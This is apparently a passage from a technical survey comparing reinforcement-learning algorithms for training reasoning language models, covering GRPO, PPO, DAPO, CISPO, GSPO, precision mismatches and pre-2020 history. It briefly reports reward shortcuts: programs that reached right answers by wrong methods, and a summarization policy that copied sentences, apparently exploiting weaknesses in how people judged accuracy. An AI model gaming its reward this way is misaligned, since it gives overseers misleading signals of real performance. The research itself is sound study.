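Carrino and colleagues ran small experiments, training on 1,800 problems from GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic questions, and limiting answers to 512 tokens. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights (about a tenth of the model's size here) instead of the whole network. All three models had already gone through instruction tuning. The experiments show that models can improve without clipping, but the answers were too short to test whether clipping matters when a model learns to reason over thousands of tokens.

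### Which modifications help under which conditions

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Alibaba tested the modifications one at a time on larger models. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both the base models and the "aligned" versions, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and reason. The team used easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 training questions each. Each round used 128 questions and eight answers per question, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer.

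Most of the modifications helped in some conditions and did nothing, or did harm, in others.

| Modification | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the standard deviation | Easy questions | Hard questions (little difference) |
| Asymmetric clipping | Aligned models | Base models (little effect or some harm) |
| Token-level loss | Base models | Aligned models (averaging within each answer did better) |
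| Overlong filtering | 8,000-token limit | 20,000-token limit (little benefit) |

The result for the standard deviation fits its formula. On easy questions, most answers soon become correct, so the standard deviation shrinks and dividing by it enlarges the gradient until training becomes unstable. On hard questions, the rewards stay varied, so the division has little effect.

Clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in the base models, which may explain why raising its upper limit made little difference there. In the aligned models, the higher limit slowed the loss of entropy. With the usual limit, the tokens clipped most often included "therefore", "if" and "but", which can start a new line of reasoning. With the higher limit of 1.28, clipping shifted towards words such as "is" and "the". This supports *DAPO*'s account of entropy collapse, though apparently not for every kind of model.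 The best limit also varied with model size. Accuracy kept rising up to 1.32, the highest value tested, for the 4-billion-parameter model, but was best at 1.28 for the larger one.

The kinds of answers that overlong filtering removed depended on the length limit. At 20,000 tokens, it mostly removed repetitive text that never ended. At 8,000, it also removed reasoning that was simply long. Teams using different limits could therefore disagree about whether to use the filter, even if they all reported their results correctly.

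The team used these tests to assemble a recipe called Lite PPO, which has no value model despite its name. It subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and uses the token-level loss. It outperformed GRPO and DAPO on the base models. On the smaller base model, the performance of GRPO and DAPO collapsed after peaking.

Lite PPO, the best recipe in the study, contains almost nothing that was new in 2024. It divides every advantage in a batch by the same standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between questions. The token-level loss also divides by a single number. With one update per batch and almost no clipping, the result is REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline and a step size that varies from batch to batch.

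Lite PPO's simplicity is better established than its win over GRPO and DAPO. The team chose its two techniques because they had done well on these base models, then tested the combination on the same models and training sets, which gives Lite PPO an advantage over methods developed elsewhere. The published configuration lists a single random seed and at most 500 steps, and all the models belong to one family. *Part I* warns that the conclusions may not carry over to other families.

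### JustRL and the effect of adding tricks

Longer training is a stronger test of whether a simple method eventually breaks down. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) used the standard GRPO program in a public software package, with the KL penalty turned off and one modification, asymmetric clipping. They left out dynamic sampling, which had produced the largest gain in *DAPO*'s ablation. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with identical settings, each for about 15 days on 32 processors.

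The first model had already learned to reason by imitating R1's answers. Over 4,380 steps, its average on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. ProRL-V2, which started from the same model and used nine training stages with changing settings, reached 53.1%. The second model's average rose from 56.7% to 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for QuestA, a method that gives the model partial solutions as hints during training. He and colleagues saw no collapse in either run.

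These comparisons are between finished models trained on different data, so the leads of 1.8 and 0.5 points don't show that plain GRPO is better. The claim that JustRL used half as much computation is also uncertain, because the estimate counts every answer at its maximum length and assumes that dynamic sampling discards half of all questions. But the runs undermine the argument that small models need elaborate training schedules to avoid instability.

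He and colleagues then ran two controlled tests on the first model, each for more than 3,000 steps. The plain recipe reached 55% on AIME 2024. Adding *DAPO*'s soft penalty for overlong answers lowered accuracy to 50%, although it had raised accuracy by three points in *DAPO*. Also adding a more permissive answer checker, meant to stop correct answers from being marked wrong, lowered accuracy to 45%.

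Part of this difference may be noise. The plain JustRL model's score on AIME 2024 is given as 52.6% in the main results, 55% in the ablation and 58% in a headline graph, a range about as wide as the penalty's apparent effect. Entropy is better evidence of a real change, since it settled at 0.5 to 0.6 in both modified runs and at 1.2 to 1.4 in the plain one. The penalty may also have been less useful here because the plain run's answers became shorter without it, going from roughly 7,000 or 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000.

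JustRL began with models that could already reason at length, so it tests how to improve such models rather than how to create them. The researchers also say they can't tell which part of their setup made it work.

### Evidence against PPO

PPO lost most clearly in a comparison on fact-checking, a task quite unlike competition mathematics. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, trained models to check factual claims in stages. The model writes questions about a claim, searches a collection of documents, answers its own questions and gives a verdict. It receives rewards for its questions and answers as well as for the verdict. On the main measure, the model gets a claim right only if its verdict is correct and its supporting evidence scores above a cutoff.

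On that measure, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 47.8% when trained with GRPO and 31.0% with PPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% with GRPO and 37.3% with PPO. The test set has 500 claims, so random variation in the choice of claims cannot plausibly explain gaps of 17 and 11 points.

The gap in verdicts alone was much smaller, at 3.3 and 2.5 points, so most of PPO's deficit came from the evidence requirement. The cutoff for the evidence score is 25. PPO averaged 28.2 and 27.2, and GRPO averaged 31.1 and 30.4. Because these averages are so close to the cutoff, a modest difference in the wording of questions and answers can change the result for many claims.

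Yang and colleagues attribute PPO's weakness to its value model, which must predict a mixture of rewards from different stages, where the size of the rewards depends on what the search finds. This explanation is reasonable, but they don't report the λ they used for PPO or any attempt to tune it. If they used the default of 0.95, PPO might have failed in the same way it did for DeepSeek, which fixed the problem by setting λ to 1. Changing the rewards affected scores about as much as changing the algorithm. When they kept GRPO but rewarded only the verdict, scores fell to 34.4% and 31.0%.

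*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* argues against repairing PPO by setting λ = 1. It says this makes PPO slow, inefficient or unstable, and supports the claim with a theorem. Let ε be the largest change in the value model's prediction from one token to the next. For λ below 1, the resulting error in the average loss stays within a multiple of ε/(1 − λ), which is 20ε when λ = 0.95. For λ = 1, the limit grows with the answer's length $T$ as εT/2, which is 5,000ε for a 10,000-token answer.

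The second limit is far too pessimistic because it allows for every prediction along the answer to change in the same direction by the largest possible amount. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - V_t$, so the error depends only on how wrong $V_t$ is. If all predictions lie between −1 and 1, the changes contribute at most 2, however long the answer is.

The paper's reported instability may still be real, because its experiments used very small sets of questions. One PPO run trained on just four olympiad problems that the model never solved, so every answer received the same reward of −0.5. When all rewards are equal, the true policy gradient is zero, so with λ = 1 any error in the value model produces an update that is pure noise. Ordinary training sets contain many questions that the model sometimes solves, and Hu and colleagues trained stably at λ = 1 with 57,000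 questions. Yuan and colleagues' finding that λ = 0.99 scored 12.5 points higher than λ = 1 is better evidence that λ = 1 hurts performance.

The same paper also finds two problems with GRPO. On unsolvable questions, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so only the KL penalty changes the model, and the shortest answers became much shorter. On easy questions, learning stopped once every answer was correct. Both problems occur when every answer in a group gets the same reward, and they should matter much less when the questions vary in difficulty.

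### Evidence against GRPO

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO, REINFORCE++ and GRPO by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. PPO reached the highest accuracy, followed by REINFORCE++ and then GRPO, but PPO trained much more slowly than REINFORCE++. REINFORCE++ is a variant of REINFORCE that normalizes advantages over the whole batch, whereas GRPO normalizes them within each group.

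GRPO also performed worse than RLOO in Wan and colleagues' web research experiments. Replacing GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which removes the length and standard deviation terms, brought no clear gain, so they attributed RLOO's advantage to fresh samples rather than to its simpler formula. This inference is sensible, though running GRPO on fresh samples would have tested it more directly. It is also consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that PPO did better with one update per batch than with several.

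This comparison has two strengths that many others lack. Wan and colleagues averaged three independent runs. They also built their system around GRPO and changed no other settings when they switched to RLOO, so any settings chosen with GRPO in mind would have favoured GRPO. But they trained for at most 320 steps, so RLOO may only have learned faster, and GRPO might have caught up with longer training.

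### Whether the rankings agree

| Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Competition mathematics | GRPO slightly ahead of PPO at λ = 1, far ahead at λ = 0.95 |
| Carrino and colleagues | School arithmetic | GRPO level with its stripped version, both ahead of raw-reward REINFORCE |
| *Part I* | Mathematics | Lite PPO ahead of GRPO and DAPO |
| *Logic-RL* | Logic puzzles | PPO, then REINFORCE++, then GRPO |
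| Wan and colleagues | Web research | RLOO ahead of GRPO, which was level with Dr. GRPO |
| Yang and colleagues | Fact verification | GRPO ahead of DAPO and PPO |

The algorithms rank differently across tasks and studies, and none comes first in all of them. PPO beats GRPO on logic puzzles, nearly matches it on mathematics and does much worse on fact verification. DAPO scored 20 points higher than GRPO in the paper that introduced it, but more than five points lower in Yang and colleagues' tests.

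The studies agree more on simplification. In the three that compared GRPO with something closer to REINFORCE with a group baseline, the simpler method did at least as well. This pattern is more informative than any single ranking, because the studies used different models and tasks. Several of the worst results came from running PPO at a low λ, omitting a baseline or having no negative advantages, all of which the older methods could avoid. None of these causes explains the collapse of GRPO and DAPO on the smaller base model in *Part I*. *Part I* attributes Lite PPO's stability there to its normalization, which doesn't divide by each group's own standard deviation.

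Unequal tuning probably explains some of the conflict between these results. In four of the six comparisons, the winner was the method that the team had proposed or built its system around. This can happen without dishonesty when a team spends months tuning its own method, then runs the alternatives once with the software's default settings. Default settings put PPO at the greatest disadvantage, because it has more settings and its default λ works poorly for long answers. Using the same settings for every method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because a learning rate that suits GRPO may not suit RLOO.

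Chance explains some of the rest. Suppose that final scores vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of two points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 2.8 points, and a team would need 32 runs of each algorithm to distinguish a true gap of one point from zero at two standard errors. None of these studies did nearly that many, so gaps of one or two points deserve little attention. A gap of 17 points is too large to attribute to seed variation of this size, but it may still result from poor tuning.

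None of the models had more than 16 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Small models take little enough compute to train many times, which makes controlled comparisons possible, but a method that is stable for a few hundred steps might fail later or on a larger model. JustRL's ablation shows that differences can appear late in training. Its three versions performed similarly for about 2,000 steps before their scores separated, while Wan and colleagues stopped at 320 steps and the configuration in *Part I* allowed up to 500.

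## Whether the modifications matter in longer and larger runs

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for differences that appear only late in training. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model that the team had first fine-tuned on examples of long reasoning. The training questions were mathematics problems, and the team held back 1,000 to measure progress.

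### Separating the ceiling from the speed

They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's accuracy on the held-back questions:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, $R_C$ the accuracy at that point, $R_0$ the starting accuracy and $A$ the ceiling. The model has made half its gain from $R_0$ to $A$ when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. A modification that raises $A$ lets the model approach a higher accuracy, while one that changes only $B$ or $C_{\text{mid}}$ saves compute. For the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, the fit gave $A = 0.61$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ GPU-hours and $B = 1.92$. On that curve the model makes 70% of its gain in the first 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% in the first 16,000.

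The baseline was GRPO with asymmetric clipping and no KL penalty. The first experiments changed one thing at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, and several changes seemed to raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's output layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's loss with the newer CISPO or GSPO loss also raised it a lot. It made little difference whether the algorithm divided by the standard deviation as GRPO does, used a batch-wide standard deviation, or didn't divide at all.

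They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings were all within 0.02 of each other, which is also the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. Other changes to the full recipe moved the ceiling by more than that.

| Version of ScaleRL | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Standard (8 billion parameters, answers up to 14,000 tokens) | 0.610 |
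| One algorithmic choice undone | within 0.02 of the rest |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches, neither of which is a new algorithm, slowed training but led to higher final performance. They moved the halfway point from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,000.

The results of the short and long tests may differ for two reasons. First, the early ceilings may be inaccurate, because they were extrapolated from perhaps 17 measurements per run, taken while accuracy was still rising. Second, the fixes may overlap, so that once one has stabilized training, the others add little. Khatri and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but they keep every component because one that looks redundant on one model may matter on another. Performance did fall when they removed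 the precision fix from ScaleRL on Scout.

The modifications reduce the compute needed only modestly. Replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If the compute needed to reach half the gain stayed the same, reaching 90% of the gain would take about 16% more compute.

### How far the curve can be trusted

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 predicted the rest closely. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the fitted curve puts the model at 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway mark and 98% by the end, which left a rise in accuracy of at most 0.03 to predict. The curve did correctly predict that accuracy would level off, whereas a power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0.

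A later re-test, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), found that the plateau usually appears only in a late stage that most training never reaches. A simple logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, fitted the measured range about as well as the S-shaped one. Extrapolation was reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but noisier in coding and planning. A ceiling estimated from a short run therefore depends partly on the chosen formula, which is a reason to trust the 16,000-hour comparisons over the 4,000-hour ones.

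Khatri and colleagues also ran recipes modelled on other teams' work. The GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which is late enough that small experiments would miss it. They trace the instability to answers that hit the length limit. Once these made up 10–15% of the total, performance usually fell and didn't recover. Their GRPO recipe also used the standard clipping constant of 0.2, whereas DeepSeek set it to 10 for R1's first stage. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, on older H800 processors, and DeepSeek allowed its answers at least 32,768 tokens. A longer limit might have prevented the GRPO recipe's failure as effectively as a new loss would.

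### CISPO: capping the weight and keeping the token

The Chinese company MiniMax developed clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization (CISPO) for a model with 456 billion parameters. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO hurt performance in the company's first experiments and failed to bring out long reasoning. Controlled tests suggested that the cause was the upper clipping limit, which the *DAPO* team had also blamed. Rare words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often exceeded this limit after the first of the 16 updates that MiniMax made from each batch, and clipping then excluded them from the remaining updates. Raising the limit, as DAPO does, helped less.

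CISPO gives each token the gradient

$$\min(\rho_{i,t},\, c)\; \hat{A}_i\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}),$$

where $c$ is a cap and the weight in front counts as a constant when the software computes the gradient. Suppose "Wait" appears in a correct answer and has become twice as likely since sampling. With an upper limit of 1.28, GRPO gives it no gradient. CISPO with a cap of 4 gives it a weight of 2, and if the word becomes ten times as likely, the weight stays at 4.

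When the importance weight is below the cap, CISPO has the same gradient as PPO without clipping, so on the first update after sampling it too is REINFORCE with a group baseline. Researchers were already truncating importance weights this way by 2018. CISPO therefore mostly removes GRPO's clipping, much as DeepSeek's very wide clipping range does.

When Qwen2.5-32B was trained on DAPO's questions, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps, which is evidence that CISPO is more efficient. MiniMax's experience with its own model comes closer to showing that GRPO needed changes to work at all, but the problem was especially pronounced in that model's unusual architecture, which replaces most of the standard attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. MiniMax also made sixteen updates per batch, which gave clipping many chances to do harm. A single update per batch would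 have avoided this.

CISPO is also easier to tune. Khatri and colleagues found no significant difference between caps of 4, 5 and 8, whereas changing the upper limit in DAPO's loss changed the fitted ceiling.

MiniMax had problems with other parts of DAPO in longer runs. As it raised the limit on answer length from 40,000 tokens towards 80,000, the ends of answers degraded into garbled text. MiniMax blamed the combination of GRPO's normalization and the token-level loss, which the *DAPO* team had valued for stability. Wrong answers grew longer faster than right ones, and because every token was weighted equally, their penalties accumulated near the end of the text. MiniMax's fixes included stopping repetitive answers early and partly returning to averaging within each answer.

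### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

Alibaba's Qwen team took a different route. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaced the separate token ratios with their geometric mean:

$$s_i = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \rho_{i,t} \right)^{1/|o_i|}.$$

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) clips or keeps each answer as a whole. Zheng and colleagues claim that it is more efficient than GRPO and that it stabilizes the training of mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a small routing component sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A slight change in the weights can send a token to different experts, and its probability may then change sharply.

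*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) describes token ratios that fluctuate by orders of magnitude for this reason. PPO's clipping doesn't fully protect against this. If a token in a wrong answer has a ratio of 10, PPO leaves it unclipped, and its penalty counts tenfold. In GSPO, a single ratio of 10 in a 1,000-token answer moves the geometric average only to 1.0023. *Rethinking GSPO* adds that the average stays stable even if 10% of tokens switch experts, but that requires the jumps to go in both directions. If 100 of the 1,000 ratios all rose to 10, the average would be 1.26, far outside GSPO's limits.

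Those limits are very narrow. Khatri and colleagues found that an upper limit of about 1.004 or 1.005 worked well, so most answers that aren't clipped have a weight close to 1, and multiplying by it changes almost nothing. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this reading with an experiment on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, in which the learning curves with and without GSPO's weights mostly overlapped. Without the weights, GSPO is close to REINFORCE with a group baseline and a rule that drops answers whose probability has changed too much.

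The evidence on whether GSPO keeps training stable is mixed. Alibaba used it for its updated Qwen3 models, including one with 480 billion parameters, according to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*. But several of Khatri and colleagues' GSPO runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, and they found no bug to explain the failure. CISPO trained Scout without trouble, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, another mixture-of-experts model, with GRPO for 10,400 steps. So GSPO is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable training of such models.

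### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Generating answers takes far more computing than training on them. Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* reports a ratio of between 5 and 14 to 1 for Ai2's Olmo 3. Most teams therefore generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both programs use the same weights and should give every token the same probability, but the probabilities can differ because the programs order and round their calculations differently.

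The policy gradient formula assumes that the answers come from the policy being trained. If they come from a slightly different one, the gradient is biased, and more rollouts don't remove the bias. Small differences also compound over long answers. If the program that generates the answers and the one that trains the model differ by 1% per token in random directions, their probabilities for a 10,000-token answer typically differ by a factor of about 2.7. Standard GRPO doesn't detect this difference, because it computes both probabilities in the importance ratio with the training program.

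MiniMax found that this mismatch kept its reward from growing. Its engineers checked each layer and traced most of the error to the output layer. When they switched that layer to 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) in both programs, the reward rose. They had not seen the problem in smaller models with standard attention and no mixture of experts. The same fix raised Khatri and colleagues' early ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which is also the ceiling they later fitted for the whole ScaleRL recipe.

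*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to the number format. Large models usually train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range of values but rounds coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, an older format of the same size. In the paper's measurements, FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

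Qi and colleagues tested the effect on 1,460 MATH questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% on them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed. A correction that weights each token by the mismatch delayed the collapse. A stricter correction, which discards answers whose mismatch is too large, prevented the collapse, but training was slow and accuracy stopped at 95%. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with importance weights and no clipping reached 99%. When they ran all the algorithms in FP16, the differences between them almost disappeared.

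### How much of the trouble was numerical

If these results hold generally, some published rankings measure how well each algorithm tolerates rounding errors. BF16 is the default, so teams that don't mention a format probably used it. Qi and colleagues also saw gains from FP16 on a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, but their full comparison of algorithms used one small model that could already reason. They made only four updates per batch, which limits the effect clipping can have. FP16's narrower range may cause overflow in very large models.

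Optimizer settings can also cause failures that look like the algorithm's fault. Most gradients in MiniMax's run were smaller than $10^{-14}$. By default, the usual optimizer adds a constant of $10^{-8}$ to the number it divides by, which shrinks the update for a gradient that small about a millionfold. MiniMax reduced the constant to $10^{-15}$. A team that kept the default might see no learning and wrongly blame GRPO.

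Numerical error is probably the best single explanation for the collapses of GRPO-style methods in BF16, but it would be too strong to say that it caused most algorithmic trouble. PPO's failure at λ = 0.95, for example, went away when teams changed λ without changing precision. Researchers also haven't agreed on one fix for the mismatch. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports another form of the mismatch, in which rounding erases most of the changes that training makes. The remedies it cites include masking tokens on which the programs disagree and adjusting the learning rate.

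A team can also avoid the mismatch by generating text at higher precision, which is slower. In Qi and colleagues' tests, BF16 training became fully stable when generation used FP32, but generation took nearly three times as long. That slowdown would be a serious burden for a large laboratory, though a team could tolerate it in a first experiment.

### What developers use in 2026

MiniMax still uses CISPO, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) applies it to train models that act over many steps. Outside the company, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites Khatri and colleagues' finding that CISPO had the best long-run performance, and *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses its update as a standard baseline. GSPO is also used in work on agents. *ACLArena* (2026) applies it at every stage of training, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) chose it over GRPO because of GRPO's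 reported instability in mixtures of experts. These choices show which methods developers trust, but most rest on the original claims rather than new comparisons. All of these methods still compare several answers to the same question, as GRPO does.

Lambert describes the KL penalty as "dropped, now creeping back". Training on single mathematics questions usually still omits it, and ScaleRL ran for 100,000 GPU-hours without it. In long agentic tasks, a model may call tools many times before it earns a reward, and the policy has often changed by the time a rollout reaches the trainer. Some developers have brought back a reference model to steady such training. Lambert's example is Composer 2, from the coding company Cursor. This part of the older recipe may therefore be useful again for long agentic tasks.

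Some practitioners now treat the variants as fixes for specific problems. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends checking the routing when token ratios spike in a mixture-of-experts model, and then considering GSPO. When the reward stays at zero, it recommends first checking the program that extracts answers and whether rewards vary within a group. If outputs change after a speed-up, it lists the generation software as the likely cause. Verma worked with one or a few processors, so these lessons come from small runs, but the large runs also suggest that no variant helps everywhere.

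### Whether a first success needed this scale

In large runs, most of the refinements save compute, reduce tuning or prevent restarts, but different teams have managed without each of them. DeepSeek used neither CISPO nor GSPO, MiniMax did not use GSPO, and Alibaba used GSPO instead of CISPO. The numerical fix in MiniMax-M1 has the best claim to being necessary, because the reward would not grow without it. A team training a smaller, ordinary model would probably not have had that problem.

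A first success also comes long before a large run ends. ScaleRL made half its gain in about 2,500 GPU-hours, and Khatri and colleagues' unrefined baseline stayed stable for about 3,500 GPU-hours, or less than two days on their 80 processors. An earlier team would have needed longer, because Khatri and colleagues used new processors and a model that had already learned from examples of long reasoning. But that team would still have seen accuracy climb well before it reached the failures that CISPO, GSPO and higher precision address.

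## What was known about reinforcement learning for text by 2020

By 2020, researchers had published almost all the formulas needed to train a reasoning model. They had rewarded networks for writing programs that returned the right answer, and OpenAI had trained GPT-2 with PPO. But reinforcement learning had a poor record on text, its results were hard to reproduce, and the usual PPO settings suited short answers.

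### Rewards from running a program

In *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016), Liang, Berant and colleagues trained a network to answer questions by writing short programs. The questions, such as "who plays meg in family guy", came with answers but no example programs. The facts came from Freebase, a database with 82 million entries and 23,000 kinds of relation between them.

For each question, the network generated several programs in a simple language. One function follows a relation from one entry to another, and others filter a list or pick its largest or smallest item. An interpreter ran each program, and the training software compared the result with the known answer. Only finished programs earned a reward. Because some questions have several correct answers, the reward was an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a program returns wrong items or misses right ones. This approach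 got the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" eight years later.

The algorithm was REINFORCE with a separate baseline for each question:

$$B(q) = \sum_{o} \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, r(q,o).$$

Here $o$ is a program, and $B(q)$ is the reward that the policy can expect on question $q$. Summing over all possible programs is infeasible, so the team used the five most probable ones their search found and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose these probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the second program is right. The baseline is then 0.2, so the right program gets an advantage of +0.8 and each wrong one gets −0.2. If GRPO sampled ten answers with the same probabilities, about two would be right and the group mean would be about 0.2. GRPO's baseline therefore existed in nearly the same form, on a language task, more than seven years before *DeepSeekMath*.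 Liang and colleagues mentioned predicting the baseline with a separate network as an interesting direction for future work. PPO training of language models later used such a network, and GRPO removed it.

REINFORCE alone did badly, with an average F1 of 47.8 (out of 100) on the validation questions. The network started from random weights, so often none of the five programs was correct. When that happened, the network learned nothing from the question, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

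To get around this, the team searched through 100 programs for each question, trained the network to imitate the best one found so far, and repeated the process with the improved network. Imitation alone scored 60.1. They then ran REINFORCE again with the best known program always included among the candidates, at a probability of at least 0.1, and reached 67.2. On the test questions, the full system scored 69.0, compared with 66.8 for the previous best system that had also learned without example programs.

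This work shares two other features with reasoning training. The search began with programs of at most two steps and moved on to three, which raised the average score of the best programs it found from 78.5 to 89.5. Some programs also earned full reward by reaching the right answer by the wrong method. For example, if a question asks where someone died, a program that looks up where they were born passes the check when the two places are the same.

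However, the trained network wrote very short programs, of which 63% had one step and none had more than three. The network was also small, with a hidden state of 50 numbers, and it was trained on CPUs because a GPU gave no significant speedup. The results show that the method worked on text, but programs of at most three steps give no evidence about answers thousands of tokens long.

### Starting without a capable model

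Two years later, Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, applied the same kind of reward to questions about Wikipedia tables. Plain REINFORCE scored below 10% on both of their benchmarks. Their own method, MAPO, keeps a memory of successful programs for each question and splits the expected reward into two parts:

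$$J = \pi_B\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[r] + (1 - \pi_B)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[r].$$

Here $\pi_B$ is the total probability that the policy gives to the programs in memory. One expectation is over those programs, and the other is over all the rest. The split leaves the objective unchanged, but training no longer has to wait for the policy to sample a successful program again.

MAPO also sets a minimum value for $\pi_B$. If the policy gives the only known correct program a probability of 0.001, eight samples would include it less than 1% of the time. With a minimum of 0.1, every update can use the program, at a hundred times the weight its probability would give it. This biases the gradient early in training, but the bias fades once the policy itself gives successful programs more than the minimum probability.

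MAPO reached 42.3% and 72.2% accuracy on the two benchmarks, averaged over five runs. Accuracy fell below 10% again when the team removed either the minimum weight or the search procedure that avoids trying the same program twice. MAPO needed both because the network had to start from random weights.

Liang and colleagues noted that the standard remedy is supervised pretraining, which they could not use because they had no example programs. Pretraining on general text and code later became a substitute, because it enables large language models to solve some problems before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, averages 15.6% on AIME. A model that solves a question at that rate has a 93% chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts, compared with 1.6% for a model that solves it 0.1% of the time. A good base model therefore makes MAPO's memory mostly unnecessary,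 and REINFORCE can work where it used to fail.

Researchers who had example programs found that reinforcement learning added little. In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to turn questions into SQL database queries. A query earned +1 if it returned the right result, −1 if it ran but returned a wrong one, and −2 if it was not valid SQL. They used one sample per question and no baseline. They first trained the network on example queries, then used reinforcement learning only for the part of the query that lists conditions. Conditions can come in any order, and a reward based on the result, unlike training by imitation, does not penalize a correct query for ordering them differently from the example.

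Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 59.4%. *SQLNet* (Xu, Liu and Song, 2017) soon avoided the ordering problem through its network design and reached 68.0% without reinforcement learning, according to Liang and colleagues' comparison. *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021) also cites the finding that reinforcement learning brought limited gains on this task. Research on training without example queries continued, for instance in *Learning to Generate Structured Queries from Natural Language with Indirect Supervision* (2018), but there was good reason in 2018 to prefer supervised training for database queries.

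### PPO on GPT-2

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) applied PPO to a large pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They asked people to choose the best of four texts, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and used PPO to raise the predicted reward. In one group of tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After training on only 5,000 human choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

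"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) already contained most of the later recipe for reasoning training. Its method subtracted a KL penalty from the reward and adjusted the penalty's strength during training, because runs that differed only in their random seed could drift different distances from the pretrained model. The paper credited the idea of the penalty to Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2017). It also reported training on the output of an automatic sentiment classifier, with no human choices involved. In September 2019 OpenAI released code for a smaller, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so anyone could download a program that ran PPO on it. Replacing the reward with a program that checks arithmetic would have been a small change.

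The training used 2 million sampled texts. R1-Zero used 5.3 million, less than three times as many, but the difference in length was much larger. The continuations in the style tasks had only 24 tokens each, so 2 million of them contain 48 million tokens. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 5,000 tokens, its run produced about 550 times as much text.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, applied the approach to models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. PPO became the usual choice for training on human feedback, and *DMoERM* (2024) still calls it the standard algorithm. Both OpenAI projects trained models to write text that people would like. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization task, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that it was exploiting simple shortcuts in how people judged accuracy.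 An exact answer check would not have had this weakness, but OpenAI was interested in tasks whose goals are hard to program.

### Where the modern components came from

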